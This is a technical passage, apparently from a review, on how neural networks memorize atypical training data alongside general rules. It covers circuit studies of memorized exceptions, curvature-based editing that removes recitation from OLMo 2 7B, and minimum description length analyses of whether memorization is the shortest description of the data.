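These methods learn the rule slowly when some labels are random. As n/d grows, their generalization error falls as 1/√(n/d), while the best possible error falls as 1/(n/d). A hundred times more data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Farné and colleagues proved the slower rate for squared error and found numerical evidence of it for hinge loss. It is an open question whether a network that learns its own features could reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

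To test the model on real images, the researchers used three classes from CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were photos of cars, each randomly labeled cat or dog. Kernel methods showed much the same trade-off as in the theory. The researchers then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, 1,228 of them cars. After training, they froze all but the last layer, which they refitted with different amounts of regularization.

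With random, untrained features, the setting that was best for cats and dogs failed to recall the labels of many cars. Features learned by a two-layer network improved both results, but some conflict between them remained. With features learned by a four-layer network, the setting that was best for cats and dogs also recalled the label of every car. Farné and colleagues don't claim that depth caused the improvement, and they can't yet explain how training produces such features.

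The image test is easier than the mathematical model in one respect. In the model, facts and rule-following examples look alike, so the learner has to store each fact among inputs that obey the rule. In the image test, cars look very different from cats and dogs. A network can give cars any labels without changing its answers on cats and dogs, the only images on which the test measured the rule. Randomly labeling some of the cats and dogs would make the test harder.

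### Exceptions that reuse the rule

A network can compute the sum of a rule and a set of corrections without having separate parts for them. Du and colleagues examined the internal computations of their addition model and of a second model that answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer this, it has to recall that Adam's mentor is Drew and then that Drew has a crush on Helen. Both models trained on data in which 5% of the answers were wrong, and both memorized the wrong answers while getting nearly all new questions right.

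The models still carried out the usual calculation when they had memorized a wrong answer. Applying the addition model's final output step to its earlier layers shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. On sums with memorized wrong answers, the third of its four layers gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time. In the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. In the second model, a simple classifier could recover the correct name from the internal state more than 30% of the time on questions with memorized wrong answers, compared with 5% for guessing.

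Du and colleagues also estimated which of the second model's internal connections each task needs. The model needed about 19% of its connections to answer new questions, and it also needed 95% of those to give the memorized wrong answers. The wrong answers required roughly the same number of additional connections. Most of the circuit for the rule was therefore part of a larger circuit for the exceptions.

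Overlap alone doesn't show that memorization depends on the rule's results, so the team erased one of them, the information about the person in the middle, from an early layer. The model became much less likely to give its memorized answers, even though in principle it could recall a memorized wrong answer to the question about Adam without working out that his mentor is Drew. Its performance on new questions fell even more.

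Other experiments suggest that each memorized answer depends on several clues. When Du and colleagues disabled the attention heads that carry a step of the reasoning, accuracy fell sharply on new questions but less on memorized ones. In the addition model, memorized answers also depended on digits that have little effect on the first digit of the correct sum.

The addition model memorized exceptions through small changes to neurons it already used for adding. For example, it memorized 3536 + 4028 = 6108, when the correct answer is 7564. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, as well as to some smaller ones. Its response to this sum was 2.07 before memorization and 0.18 afterwards, although its overall pattern of responses had changed little. To test whether such changes account for memorization in general, the team replaced the neurons' activity, one layer at a time,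 with activity from an early training snapshot. In the relevant layers, this removed much of the memorization and raised accuracy on new sums to 100%.

The model behaves much like f₀ + Δ, since it computes the rule's answer (f₀) and then corrects it (Δ). Removing the corrections left the rule intact, but damaging the rule also damaged the exceptions.

Du and colleagues trained these small models from scratch, with wrong answers in 2% to 10% of the data. Every exception contradicted a rule the model had learned. A memorized poem is different because no rule determines the correct next line, so the model has no rule-based answer to override.

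### Removing recitation from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorized text in the weights of larger models using loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had found high curvature around individual memorized examples, because a small change to the weights can destroy an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues argue that when curvature is averaged over many examples, memorization is associated with low curvature instead.

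Suppose a model uses one direction in its weights to recite a single passage. The loss curvature along that direction is 100 on that passage and 0 on 999 others, so it averages 0.1. Another direction supports a grammar rule that all 1,000 passages use, and its curvature is 1 on each. The recitation direction's average curvature is ten times lower, even though its curvature is far higher on its own passage. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove recitation and leave shared skills in place.

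Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the team estimated it separately for each weight matrix W.

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each matrix they recorded the inputs and the gradients, which show how the loss responds to changes in the matrix's outputs.
2. They found the main directions along which the inputs vary, v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. They did the same for the gradients, with directions u₁, u₂ and strengths t₁, t₂.
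3. They rewrote W as a sum of pieces, one for each pair of directions: W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The estimated curvature of a piece is tᵢ × sⱼ.
4. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total, and deleted the rest.

For example, if there are two directions on each side, with strengths 9 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 81, 9, 9 and 1. Keeping at least 60% of the total curvature requires only the first piece, so an edit can delete most of the pieces while retaining most of the curvature.

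The main test used OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The team edited parts of three of its layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. They then prompted it with 64 tokens from training passages it had memorized and checked whether it produced the next 48. They also tested whether it could complete the last eight tokens of famous quotations. They compared this edit with two other methods: BalancedSubnet, which is given passages to forget and learns which weights to delete, and singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the pieces of a matrix by size and ignores curvature. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts other text, so lower is better.

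| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit removed most recitation, including quotations not used to tune it, while BalancedSubnet mainly suppressed the kind of text on its list. The edit also raised perplexity, which means the model needs about 0.26 more bits to encode each token of ordinary text.

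The SVD edit did about as well on this model, which weakens the case that curvature is the key factor. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a model with 1 billion weights, which completed 28% of the quotations after that edit and 40% after the SVD edit. Neither method needs a list of passages to forget, but the team used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

They also trained an image classifier on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. After the edit, the model reproduced only 3.5% of these random labels, down from 81.6%. Its accuracy on the true labels of the same images rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, even though training had never provided those labels. As in the addition model, removing the exception restored the rule's answer. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A model trained without any random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit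 recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. SVD removed the random labels equally well but raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

### From logic to recitation

The curvature edit to OLMo 2 7B damaged some skills far more than others. The table gives the edited model's accuracy as a share of the original's, with a range because each row covers several tests.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
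| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

A math word problem shows how specific the damage was. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a set of harder exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

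The model's accuracy on factual questions also varied with how common the relation was. It answered questions about common relations, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before, but its accuracy on the least common ones, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78%. The team ranked the relations using an indirect measure of frequency from an earlier OLMo model, so the order is approximate.

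Merullo and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may have memorized its arithmetic, or exact calculation may use precise machinery that most text doesn't need. The edit can't distinguish the two, because a direction is flat on average whenever few inputs depend on it. The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition, for example, implements a general rule. If a language model had a similar circuit but needed it for only one sentence in a million, the circuit would look as flat as a memorized passage. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how widely the model uses each mechanism than of how much it memorized.

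### How far can the two be separated?

The curvature edit only partly separates memorization from generalization. In one layer of OLMo 2 7B, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both kinds of text therefore use both sets of directions, but to different degrees. Merullo and colleagues conclude that memorization is hard to pinpoint and is probably spread widely through the model.

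Studies that try to locate individual memories in a network have had mixed results. Pratyush Maini and co-authors reported in 2023 that image classifiers often depend on only about five neurons or channels to memorize an example, and that these can be in many different layers. In 2024, Niklas Stoehr and co-authors found that a small language model's memory of whole paragraphs was spread over many components, though one early attention head, which focuses on rare words, seemed especially important. Also in 2024, Ting-Yun Chang and co-authors tested five methods for locating memorized text. All had some success, but even the best picked out neurons that also mattered for other memorized text.

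Also in 2024, Jing Huang and co-authors inserted new passages into the continued training of Pythia models. They concluded that the models use their general ability to predict language when reciting a passage, much as Du and colleagues found that wrong answers draw on the rule. This may explain why results differ for images and text. Memorizing an image's label requires one small correction at the end of a calculation, while reciting a paragraph requires dozens of correct tokens in a row, most of which ordinary knowledge of the language helps to predict.

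Huang's team also found that models can retain text after attempts to delete it. They tested edited models with prompts from shifted positions in a passage. This raised the average length of exact recitation from 19 to 35 tokens after one older deletion method and from 23 to 36 after another. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test on their own edit, and the average rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Their edit left less text to recover, but it still hid some passages without erasing them. They also expect that further training could bring memorized text back.

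Another approach is to keep memorized data separate from the start. Maini's team tried this with image classifiers by assigning each training example a few neurons that were active only for that example. Switching off all such neurons after training cut accuracy on memorized examples from 100% to 3%. In 2025, Gaurav Ghosal and co-authors extended the idea to language models with a method called Memorization Sinks. Each training document activates its own fixed set of extra neurons every time it recurs, while all documents share the other neurons. The model then tends to store a repeated document's exact wording in that document's own neurons, which developers can delete after training. In models with around a billion weights, this isolated repeated text while preserving general language ability. Ghosal's team also found that ordinary training entangles natural-sounding text with general language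 skills, which makes that text hard to remove afterwards.

How well general rules and memorized exceptions can be separated depends partly on how the network was trained and partly on what counts as memorization. Deleting the exact wording of a web page from a model does little harm, but few documents mention a company's chief executive either, and users may well ask who that is. Methods that sort a network's contents by how many inputs use them will tend to group rare facts and seldom-used rules with recited passages.

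## Is memorization the shortest description of atypical data?

A network that stores both a general rule and a list of exceptions may still be close to the simplest description of its training data, depending on how many bits the exceptions take to write down and on what "simplest" means. The calculations below derive the number of bits from standard coding formulas rather than measuring it in trained networks.

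### Three ways to write down the labels

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the two-part code as a message from Alice to Bob, who has the inputs but needs the labels. Alice first sends a model, then any information about the labels that the model doesn't capture.

Suppose there are n examples in c classes, and some rule gives the wrong label for k of them. Alice has three options:

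- She can send a table of all the labels, which takes n log₂ c bits.
- She can send the rule and a list of its exceptions. This takes the length of the rule, plus log₂(n choose k) bits for the positions of the exceptions, plus k log₂(c − 1) bits for their labels. Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k positions out of n. With the list included, her model fits every example.
- She can send the rule with its error rate, ε = k/n, and leave the errors to the second part of the message. Her model then gives probability 1 − ε to the rule's answer and ε/(c − 1) to each other label. A label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits.

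A dataset the size of CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and c = 10. If the rule is wrong on 5% of the examples, k is 2,500.

| Description | Calculation | Bits, not counting the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all labels | 50,000 × 3.32 | 166,096 |
| Rule with a list of exceptions | 14,313 + 2,500 × 3.17 | 22,238 |
| Rule with errors left over | 47,500 × 0.074 + 2,500 × 7.49 | 22,245 |

Sending k or ε adds at most about 16 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) also gives about 166,000 bits for the table and uses that figure as the baseline that a trained network has to beat.

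The rule therefore shortens the message if describing it takes fewer than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. This limit depends on how often the rule is wrong.

| Labels the rule gets wrong | Bits for the exceptions | Longest rule that still beats the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,600 | 20 kilobytes |
| 5% | 22,200 | 18 kilobytes |
| 20% | 67,800 | 12 kilobytes |
| 50% | 129,200 | 4.6 kilobytes |
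| 90% | 166,100 | None |

The last row describes random labels. Any rule chosen in advance gets about 90% of them wrong, so listing its exceptions takes as many bits as the table, and the rule itself adds more. Fitting the rule to the labels would not help either, because almost certainly no code for random labels is much shorter than the table.

The two descriptions that use the rule differ by only 7 bits. Both must specify which examples break the rule and what their labels are, and this information takes the same space in either part of the message.

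### If the model must fit every label

One common definition of the simplest solution is the shortest rule that agrees with every observed example. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Because the rule must fit every example, it has to include the exceptions when labels are unpredictable. A network that memorized those exceptions would therefore not have missed a simpler solution.

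Alice's list refers to examples by their position, which a network never sees. It has to recognize an exception from the input itself. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, worked out how much this adds for problems with two classes. Storing enough of each exceptional input to tell it apart from the others would be expensive. At about 31 bits per input, 2,500 exceptions would take 78,000 bits, compared with about 14,300 for their positions. Manoj and Srebro proved that a much shorter program exists:

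1. Take a huge, fixed family of random-looking functions, each of which marks about 5% of all possible inputs.
2. The chance that one of these functions marks all 2,500 exceptions and none of the other 47,500 training inputs is about 1 in 2^14,320.
3. A family with somewhat more than 2^14,320 members can therefore include a suitable function for every possible set of exceptions. The program stores the function's number in the family, which takes little more than 14,320 bits, and reverses the rule's answer on every marked input.

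A program can fit every label with barely more bits than it takes to state the rule and list the positions. Nobody could run this program, because it finds the family by trying all possible functions in turn, but it shows how short a perfect fit can be.

This program also predicts worse than the rule alone. The function marks 5% of new inputs too, and the program reverses the rule's answer on them even though they are no more likely than others to have noisy labels. On new labels with the same 5% noise, the program's error is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, while the rule's is 5%. Manoj and Srebro proved that when the label noise is random, the shortest program that fits every label approaches this error as the data grow. It has just enough bits to record the noise and none to record which inputs were in the training set, so it also reverses the rule's answer on about 5% of new inputs. A longer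 program that stored the exceptional inputs would apply the rule to new inputs and keep the error at 5%.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) builds a similar neural network. Some of its weights compute the rule and others memorize which labels are reversed. Two extra layers combine the results. The paper also proves that, with enough suitable data, the smallest network that fits all the noisy labels predicts not much worse than the best possible classifier.

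### If errors may be left over

If Alice only wants the shortest message, it makes no difference whether she memorizes all the exceptions or leaves them all as prediction errors, because each one adds about 7.4 bits either way. Lengthening the list from 2,499 entries to 2,500 takes 4.25 bits for the position and 3.17 for the label, or 7.42 in total. If she leaves the exceptions as errors, a wrong prediction takes 7.49 bits and a right one takes 0.07, so each error also adds 7.42 bits.

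The tie does not hold for every mixture. If Alice lists an arbitrary half of the exceptions, her message also reveals which half she chose, which wastes almost 2,500 bits. She can avoid this by dividing the exceptions in a way Bob can work out himself, such as listing those in the first half of the dataset.

Description length is therefore the same whether or not the model memorizes a singleton whose label no pattern predicts. The calculation covers only the training set, so it doesn't count any answers on new data that storing the exception would improve.

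The tie in description length ends when exceptions share a pattern. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) divides the total description length into the length of the model, which is fixed, and a part that grows with the number of examples. A more complex model gives a shorter total only once there are enough examples to make up for its extra length.

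The same reasoning applies to a rare kind of example. Suppose a sub-rule for one kind takes 100 bits, and storing each member as an exception takes 7.4 bits. The sub-rule shortens the message once there are at least 14 members. If the kind makes up 1 in 10,000 examples, a dataset of 50,000 contains about five members, which take only 37 bits to store separately. A dataset of 500,000 contains about fifty, which would take 370 bits. A network that stores each member separately may therefore have found the shortest description of the smaller dataset, but it would have missed a shorter description of the larger one.

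### Passages that repeat

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a two-part code can store a repeated passage once in the model. Repetition can therefore make a passage worth storing even when no rule predicts it.

A model that knows English but not a particular 100-token passage might need 3 bits per token to encode it, or 300 bits for each copy. Storing the passage in the model takes 300 bits once, but the message must also specify where each copy begins. In a text of one billion tokens, this takes about log₂(1,000,000,000 choose m) bits for m copies.

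| Copies | Bits if the model doesn't store the passage | Bits if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 330 |
| 2 | 600 | 359 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 577 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 21,700 |

Storing the passage shortens the total description once the data contains at least two copies. Specifying where a single copy begins takes about 30 bits, as many as encoding its first ten tokens. A language model would need about the same number of bits if it predicted the opening as usual, then recognized the passage and reproduced the rest.

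Whether the shortest description stores an exception can depend on how often the exception appears in the data. In a list where each verb appears once, the shortest description may either store "went" as the past tense of "go" or leave it as an error. In ordinary text, "went" appears many times, and leaving it as an error would add several bits each time, so the shortest description stores it.

### What ordinary training rewards

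Ordinary training loss includes only the second part of the message. Storing an exception in the weights therefore lowers the loss by 7.4 bits without any penalty for the storage, and storing a passage that occurs once lowers it by 300 bits.

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, studied what happens between these two ways of counting. For problems with two classes, their learner minimizes

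λ × (bits for the model) + log₂(m choose number of errors)

where m is the number of training examples. When λ is 1, this is the length of the two-part code. As λ approaches 0, the learner picks the shortest model that fits everything. In the CIFAR-10 example, storing an exception costs 7.4λ bits and saves 7.4, so the learner should store it when λ is below 1 and leave it over when λ is above 1. Ordinary training resembles λ = 0, except that the loss doesn't even favor the shorter of two perfect fits. Other influences, such as weight decay or limited training time, may still discourage memorization.

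In the searches by Abudy and colleagues, leaving out the model's length did more harm on a fragment of English than on the parentheses. Both English searches started from an 870-bit network that handled the fragment perfectly. The search that penalized description length found a 414-bit network that came within 2% of the optimum on test sentences. When the search only capped the network's size, the network grew to 2,625 bits. The 1,755 bits added to the starting network shortened the description of the training sentences by at most about 130 bits, and the larger network did 39% worse than the optimum on the test.

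The shortest two-part code doesn't guarantee the best predictions either. Zhu and Srebro calculated the largest error their learner can have, however much data it gets, over all datasets and all ways of encoding the models. Their formulas give these values when a rule with an error of 5% is available:

| λ | Largest possible error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | Close to 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
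| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 10% |
| Growing with the square root of the number of examples | 5% |

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, had already shown how the ordinary two-part code can fail. Their example has one good rule and infinitely many bad ones, so some bad rule fits the whole training set by luck, and naming it takes fewer bits than listing the good rule's errors. Even if the good rule is wrong only 20% of the time, the code can select a rule that is wrong nearly 36% of the time, and more data does not help. These are worst cases, and the code may do far better on ordinary datasets.

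### Separating regularity from noise

The total length doesn't determine where the model should end and the noise begin. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to draw the line, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, later analyzed in detail. A model in this theory is a finite set S of possible datasets that includes the actual data x. Once Bob knows the set, Alice needs log₂|S| bits to tell him which member is the real one. The structure function gives the smallest number of such bits for models of limited complexity:

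h(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

K(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set. As α grows, the function allows more complex models, and fewer bits remain to be explained.

Suppose the rule in the CIFAR-10 example takes 40,000 bits, the exceptions follow no pattern, and no shorter description of the labels exists. The table rounds to the nearest thousand bits.

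| Set of possible label lists | Bits for the model | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lists of 50,000 labels | Almost 0 | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| Lists that break the rule in exactly 2,500 places | 40,000 | 22,000 | 62,000 |
| The same, with the exceptions in the first half fixed | 51,000 | 11,000 | 62,000 |
| Only the actual list | 62,000 | 0 | 62,000 |

The rule reduces the total by 104,000 bits. After that, each extra bit in the model removes one bit from the remainder, so the total stays the same. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the simplest model that reaches the minimum total the minimal sufficient statistic. Here, that model consists of the rule and the number of its exceptions. Models with more bits describe the same regularities plus more and more of the noise.

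*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that a model containing only the data itself always achieves the minimum total description length. Minimizing the total is therefore not enough, and the model should also be simple, with a total close to the minimum. On this view, memorized noise isn't part of the simplest adequate model, even though storing it there doesn't increase the total.

The data x must also be typical of the model, a set S that contains x. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, measure this by the randomness deficiency, log₂|S| − K(x|S), where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given S. If an exception fell on every twentieth image, a short program could list all the positions, so the deficiency would be large and the pattern would belong in the model.

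Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, describes a serious weakness in Kolmogorov's line between model and noise. If any computable set may serve as a model, then for practically all real-world data, a model of very few bits achieves nearly the minimum total description length. Such a model specifies little more than "one of the outputs of programs of this length", and the remaining bits pick out the right output, so the rule itself ends up in the part that was supposed to be noise. Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise requires substantial limits on the models and on how they are encoded.

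Finzi and colleagues look for the program that gives the shortest two-part code within a time limit. If several programs tie, they take the shortest. They call this program's length the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits are noise. Random data have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign all outcomes the same probability. They also average over all the datasets a source might produce, so memorizing the noise in one of them would not help.

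Under a time limit, what counts as structure and what counts as noise depends on the learner's computing power. The pseudorandom labels that Feldman described therefore count as noise for a time-limited learner, even though a short program generates them.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses new data to distinguish memorization from generalizable learning. Its measure adds up the bits a model needs for each training label just before it trains on that label, then subtracts the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new labels. Memorized random labels contribute nothing on average, provided the model doesn't become overconfident on new inputs. Rare knowledge counts in proportion to how often it is useful, so a sub-rule that saves 7.4 bits on 1 in 10,000 inputs contributes 0.00074 bits per example.

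### Two meanings of "simplest solution"

If the simplest solution is the shortest model that fits every training example, it can be a rule with stored exceptions, and memorization is not evidence that training missed something simpler. The main argument for this definition is that models are often trained to fit their data perfectly, and a model that leaves errors hasn't done so. But the definition also makes typing errors and mislabeled photos part of the solution, and the shortest perfect fit can predict worse on new data than the rule alone.

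The simplest solution can also mean the simplest model that captures all the regularity in the data. A network that memorizes noise encodes more than this model does. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by a rule, since a grammar of English doesn't include the misprints in the books it was based on. But it requires a boundary between regularity and noise, which depends on the models allowed. A correct exception that appears only once can also look just like an error.

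The two readings give the same answer for much of what networks memorize. Under both, the shortest description includes a passage that occurs a thousand times but no separate entry for "walked", which the past-tense rule already covers. The readings differ on details that occur once and follow no pattern.

Under either reading, the answer also depends on the language used to measure description length. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length by at most a constant. If that constant were a few thousand bits, a rule that saves 104,000 bits would still give the shorter description, but a few bits are enough to break the tie for a singleton.

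The choice of code matters more with neural networks because the precision of the weights affects the balance between the two parts of the message, as Yang, Shi and colleagues note. The models that Morris and colleagues filled with random text held about 3.6 bits in each 16-bit weight. If a code uses all 16 bits for each weight, storing a 7.4-bit exception takes about 33 bits. Storing it would then shorten the message only if the same exception occurred at least five times, so it would be clearly better to leave exceptions that occur only once as errors.

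The language can also change which function is simplest. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that the shortest fits in two languages may agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere. Manoj and Srebro showed that in a general-purpose programming language, the shortest perfect fit has at most about 18% error if a short rule with 5% error exists and there is enough data. Zhu and Srebro showed that in a badly chosen language the error can approach 100%. A perfect fit is short in a general-purpose programming language because the language can express "this rule, except for these cases" with little extra length, which some other languages can't do.

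## Do trained networks come close to the shortest fit?

A rule with stored exceptions can be the shortest perfect fit to atypical data, but a trained network may be much longer. Ordinary training doesn't penalize length, so any preference for short solutions has to come from the network's design, its random starting weights or the way training searches. Researchers have found such a preference in several experiments, but in others training missed short solutions or moved away from them.

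### What random networks compute

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis drew random weights for a small untrained network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 possible settings, so a string of 128 bits records everything the network computes, and there are 2^128 possible functions. In a sample of ten billion networks, some functions came up again and again, and these had simple strings. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats.

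The team measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv compression, a method related to the one used in zip files. It counts new patterns in a string from left to right, so 128 zeros score very low and 128 coin flips score high. The maximum probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as this score rose. The score is a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which for strings this short depends heavily on the choice of programming language.

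In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard and co-authors examined whether this preference for simple functions carries over to trained networks. The preference has to be strong to outweigh the number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. They varied its strength by changing the spread of the starting weights. With a wide spread, random networks favored simple functions less, and trained networks generalized worse when the target function was simple. They could also predict which functions training would find from how often random networks computed each function and how well it fitted the data.

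In 2023, Micah Goldblum and co-authors reported that even language models with random weights tend to generate simple sequences, and that networks designed for images can compress data from unrelated fields. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, by Goldblum's co-author Andrew Gordon Wilson, describes this shared tendency as a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. The experiments support the weaker claim that the networks are biased towards outputs that a practical compressor can shorten.

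The preference for short programs may also depend on the architecture. Musat looked for it in networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and can in principle run any program. If the weights of such networks are drawn independently at random, then as the networks grow without limit, either almost none have a small weight norm or almost all never produce any output. This partly negative result leaves open whether random weights in such networks favor short programs.

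### Describing a network by its training

Writing out the millions of weights in a trained network takes far more space than a table of the training labels. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier measured how much shorter the description becomes with prequential coding, which avoids sending the weights. In this setup, Alice has the images and their labels, and she sends the labels to Bob, who has only the images.

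1. Alice sends the first few labels with a code that treats all ten classes as equally likely, at 3.32 bits each.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same network on these labels, with the same random seed, so they get identical weights.
3. Alice encodes the next batch of labels with the network's predictions.
4. They both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Bob has every label.

Bob can then train the final network himself. The total length is

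−log₂ p₁(y₁) − log₂ p₂(y₂) − … − log₂ pₙ(yₙ)

where pᵢ is the prediction of a network trained only on labels before the i-th. In practice, Blier and Ollivier retrained after batches rather than after every label. A network that learns a good rule from few examples gives a short code.

The table compares codes for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels. The figures marked "over" count only the weights, not the labels that the network fails to predict.

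| Code | Bits | Relative to a table of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all labels | 166,000 | 1 |
| All weights at 32 bits each | over 428 million | over 2,500 |
| Weights after standard network compression | over 14 million | over 83 |
| Weights restricted to 2,900 random directions | over 92,800 | over 0.56 |
| Variational code | 89,000 | 0.54 |
| Prequential code | 45,300 | 0.27 |

The variational code replaces each exact weight with a range of values, and training directly minimizes the code's length. It was still about twice as long as the prequential code. The rows describe different networks. The network used for the prequential code classified 93.3% of test images correctly, while those for the two rows above it classified at most about 70% correctly.

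Blier and Ollivier show that a network with many weights can still compress its labels. But the prequential code describes the network by giving instructions for training it, and by that standard almost any network is close to the shortest fit. Anyone who has the images and a perfect fit can work out the labels, so the fit can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the labels. Anyone who also has the training code and the random seed can use the images and labels to rebuild the trained network. So if training is exactly repeatable and fits every label, the network's shortest description is longer than the shortest fit by at most about the length of the training code and the seed.

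A program that stores every training photo and copies the label of the nearest one also passes this test. So does a network that has memorized sums but hasn't yet learned to generalize, because a short program can generate the sums and rerun the training. A useful comparison has to exclude such shortcuts by using the shortest program that works without the training data and runs about as fast as the network.

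### How large are networks that fit random labels?

Random labels are a convenient test because the minimum number of bits needed to fit them is known. A perfect fit to 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels needs about 166,000 bits. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on such labels had 1.2 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, that is 38 million bits, about 230 times the minimum. Morris and colleagues came much closer when they filled language models with random text. Those models' files were only about 4.4 times as large as the information they held. File size is only an upper bound on the number of bits a network needs, since many digits of a weight may not affect what the network does.

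Better compression reduces a network's size when the labels follow a pattern. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) found highly compressible networks that fitted real labels, but the networks that fitted shuffled labels were not compressible. The counting argument for random strings guarantees the shuffled-label result, so that result doesn't show how close the networks came to the minimum size.

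Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers on handwritten digits and found that it did not memorize random labels when training minimized description length. Ordinary training fitted the random labels. When training minimized the variational code instead, the network gave every class equal probability, and its weights held no information about the labels. This agrees with the code-length arithmetic, in which storing an unpredictable label saves nothing overall. With true labels, the variational code was shorter than the table of labels, and about half of the code described the weights.

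Prequential coding isn't a good way to measure networks that have memorized random labels. Donoway and colleagues point out that no predictor can beat uniform guessing on random labels it hasn't seen. A network that has memorized the earlier labels and become confident about new images will do worse than uniform guessing, so its prequential code will be longer than a table of the labels.

Attri and Guth found that networks trained on the same random labels make different predictions on new images. If one perfect fit were much shorter than all the others and training always found it, the networks would make the same predictions. But many perfect fits to random labels probably have nearly the same length, so the differences are only weak evidence that training fails to find the shortest one.

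### Predicting which feature a network will use

Marty and colleagues tested the compression view by predicting when a network would switch from a simple feature to a more complex one. The shortest two-part code should switch to the complex feature when the number of training examples reaches

N = (extra bits to describe the complex feature) / (bits it saves per label)

Their networks' task was to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. The team colored each image, added a watermark to some, and set up two situations.

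- **Color or shape:** The color predicted the label 75% of the time, and the digit's shape predicted it perfectly. A feature that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits per label. If recognizing digits took 2,000 more bits to describe than the color rule, the switch to shape should come at about 2,500 images.
- **Shape or watermark:** The team reversed 15% of the labels, so the shape was right only 85% of the time. Each image also had one of 100 random watermarks. Together, the watermark and the color gave the label exactly, but using them required memorizing which watermarks belonged to which of two groups.

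To estimate how many bits it takes to describe a feature, the team shuffled all the other features, trained networks on increasingly large samples and recorded the loss on new examples. Following the prequential approach, they added up the amounts by which this loss exceeded its final level. A feature is simple by this measure if a network learns it from few examples.

They then trained ordinary networks on the unshuffled data. To find out which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. As predicted, networks in the first situation used color when trained on small samples and shape when trained on larger ones. In the second, networks used shape at intermediate sample sizes and the watermarks at larger ones.

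The team varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Across these variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in absolute terms. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it includes only solutions that rely on a single type of feature, but real networks switched gradually.

In the second situation, reversed labels look like exceptions to the shape rule until the network learns the watermarks. So whether storing these labels separately is the best available description depends on which patterns the network can learn. The watermark pattern can also be a bad one to learn, because a network that relies on it would fail on images with new watermarks even though the digits hadn't changed.

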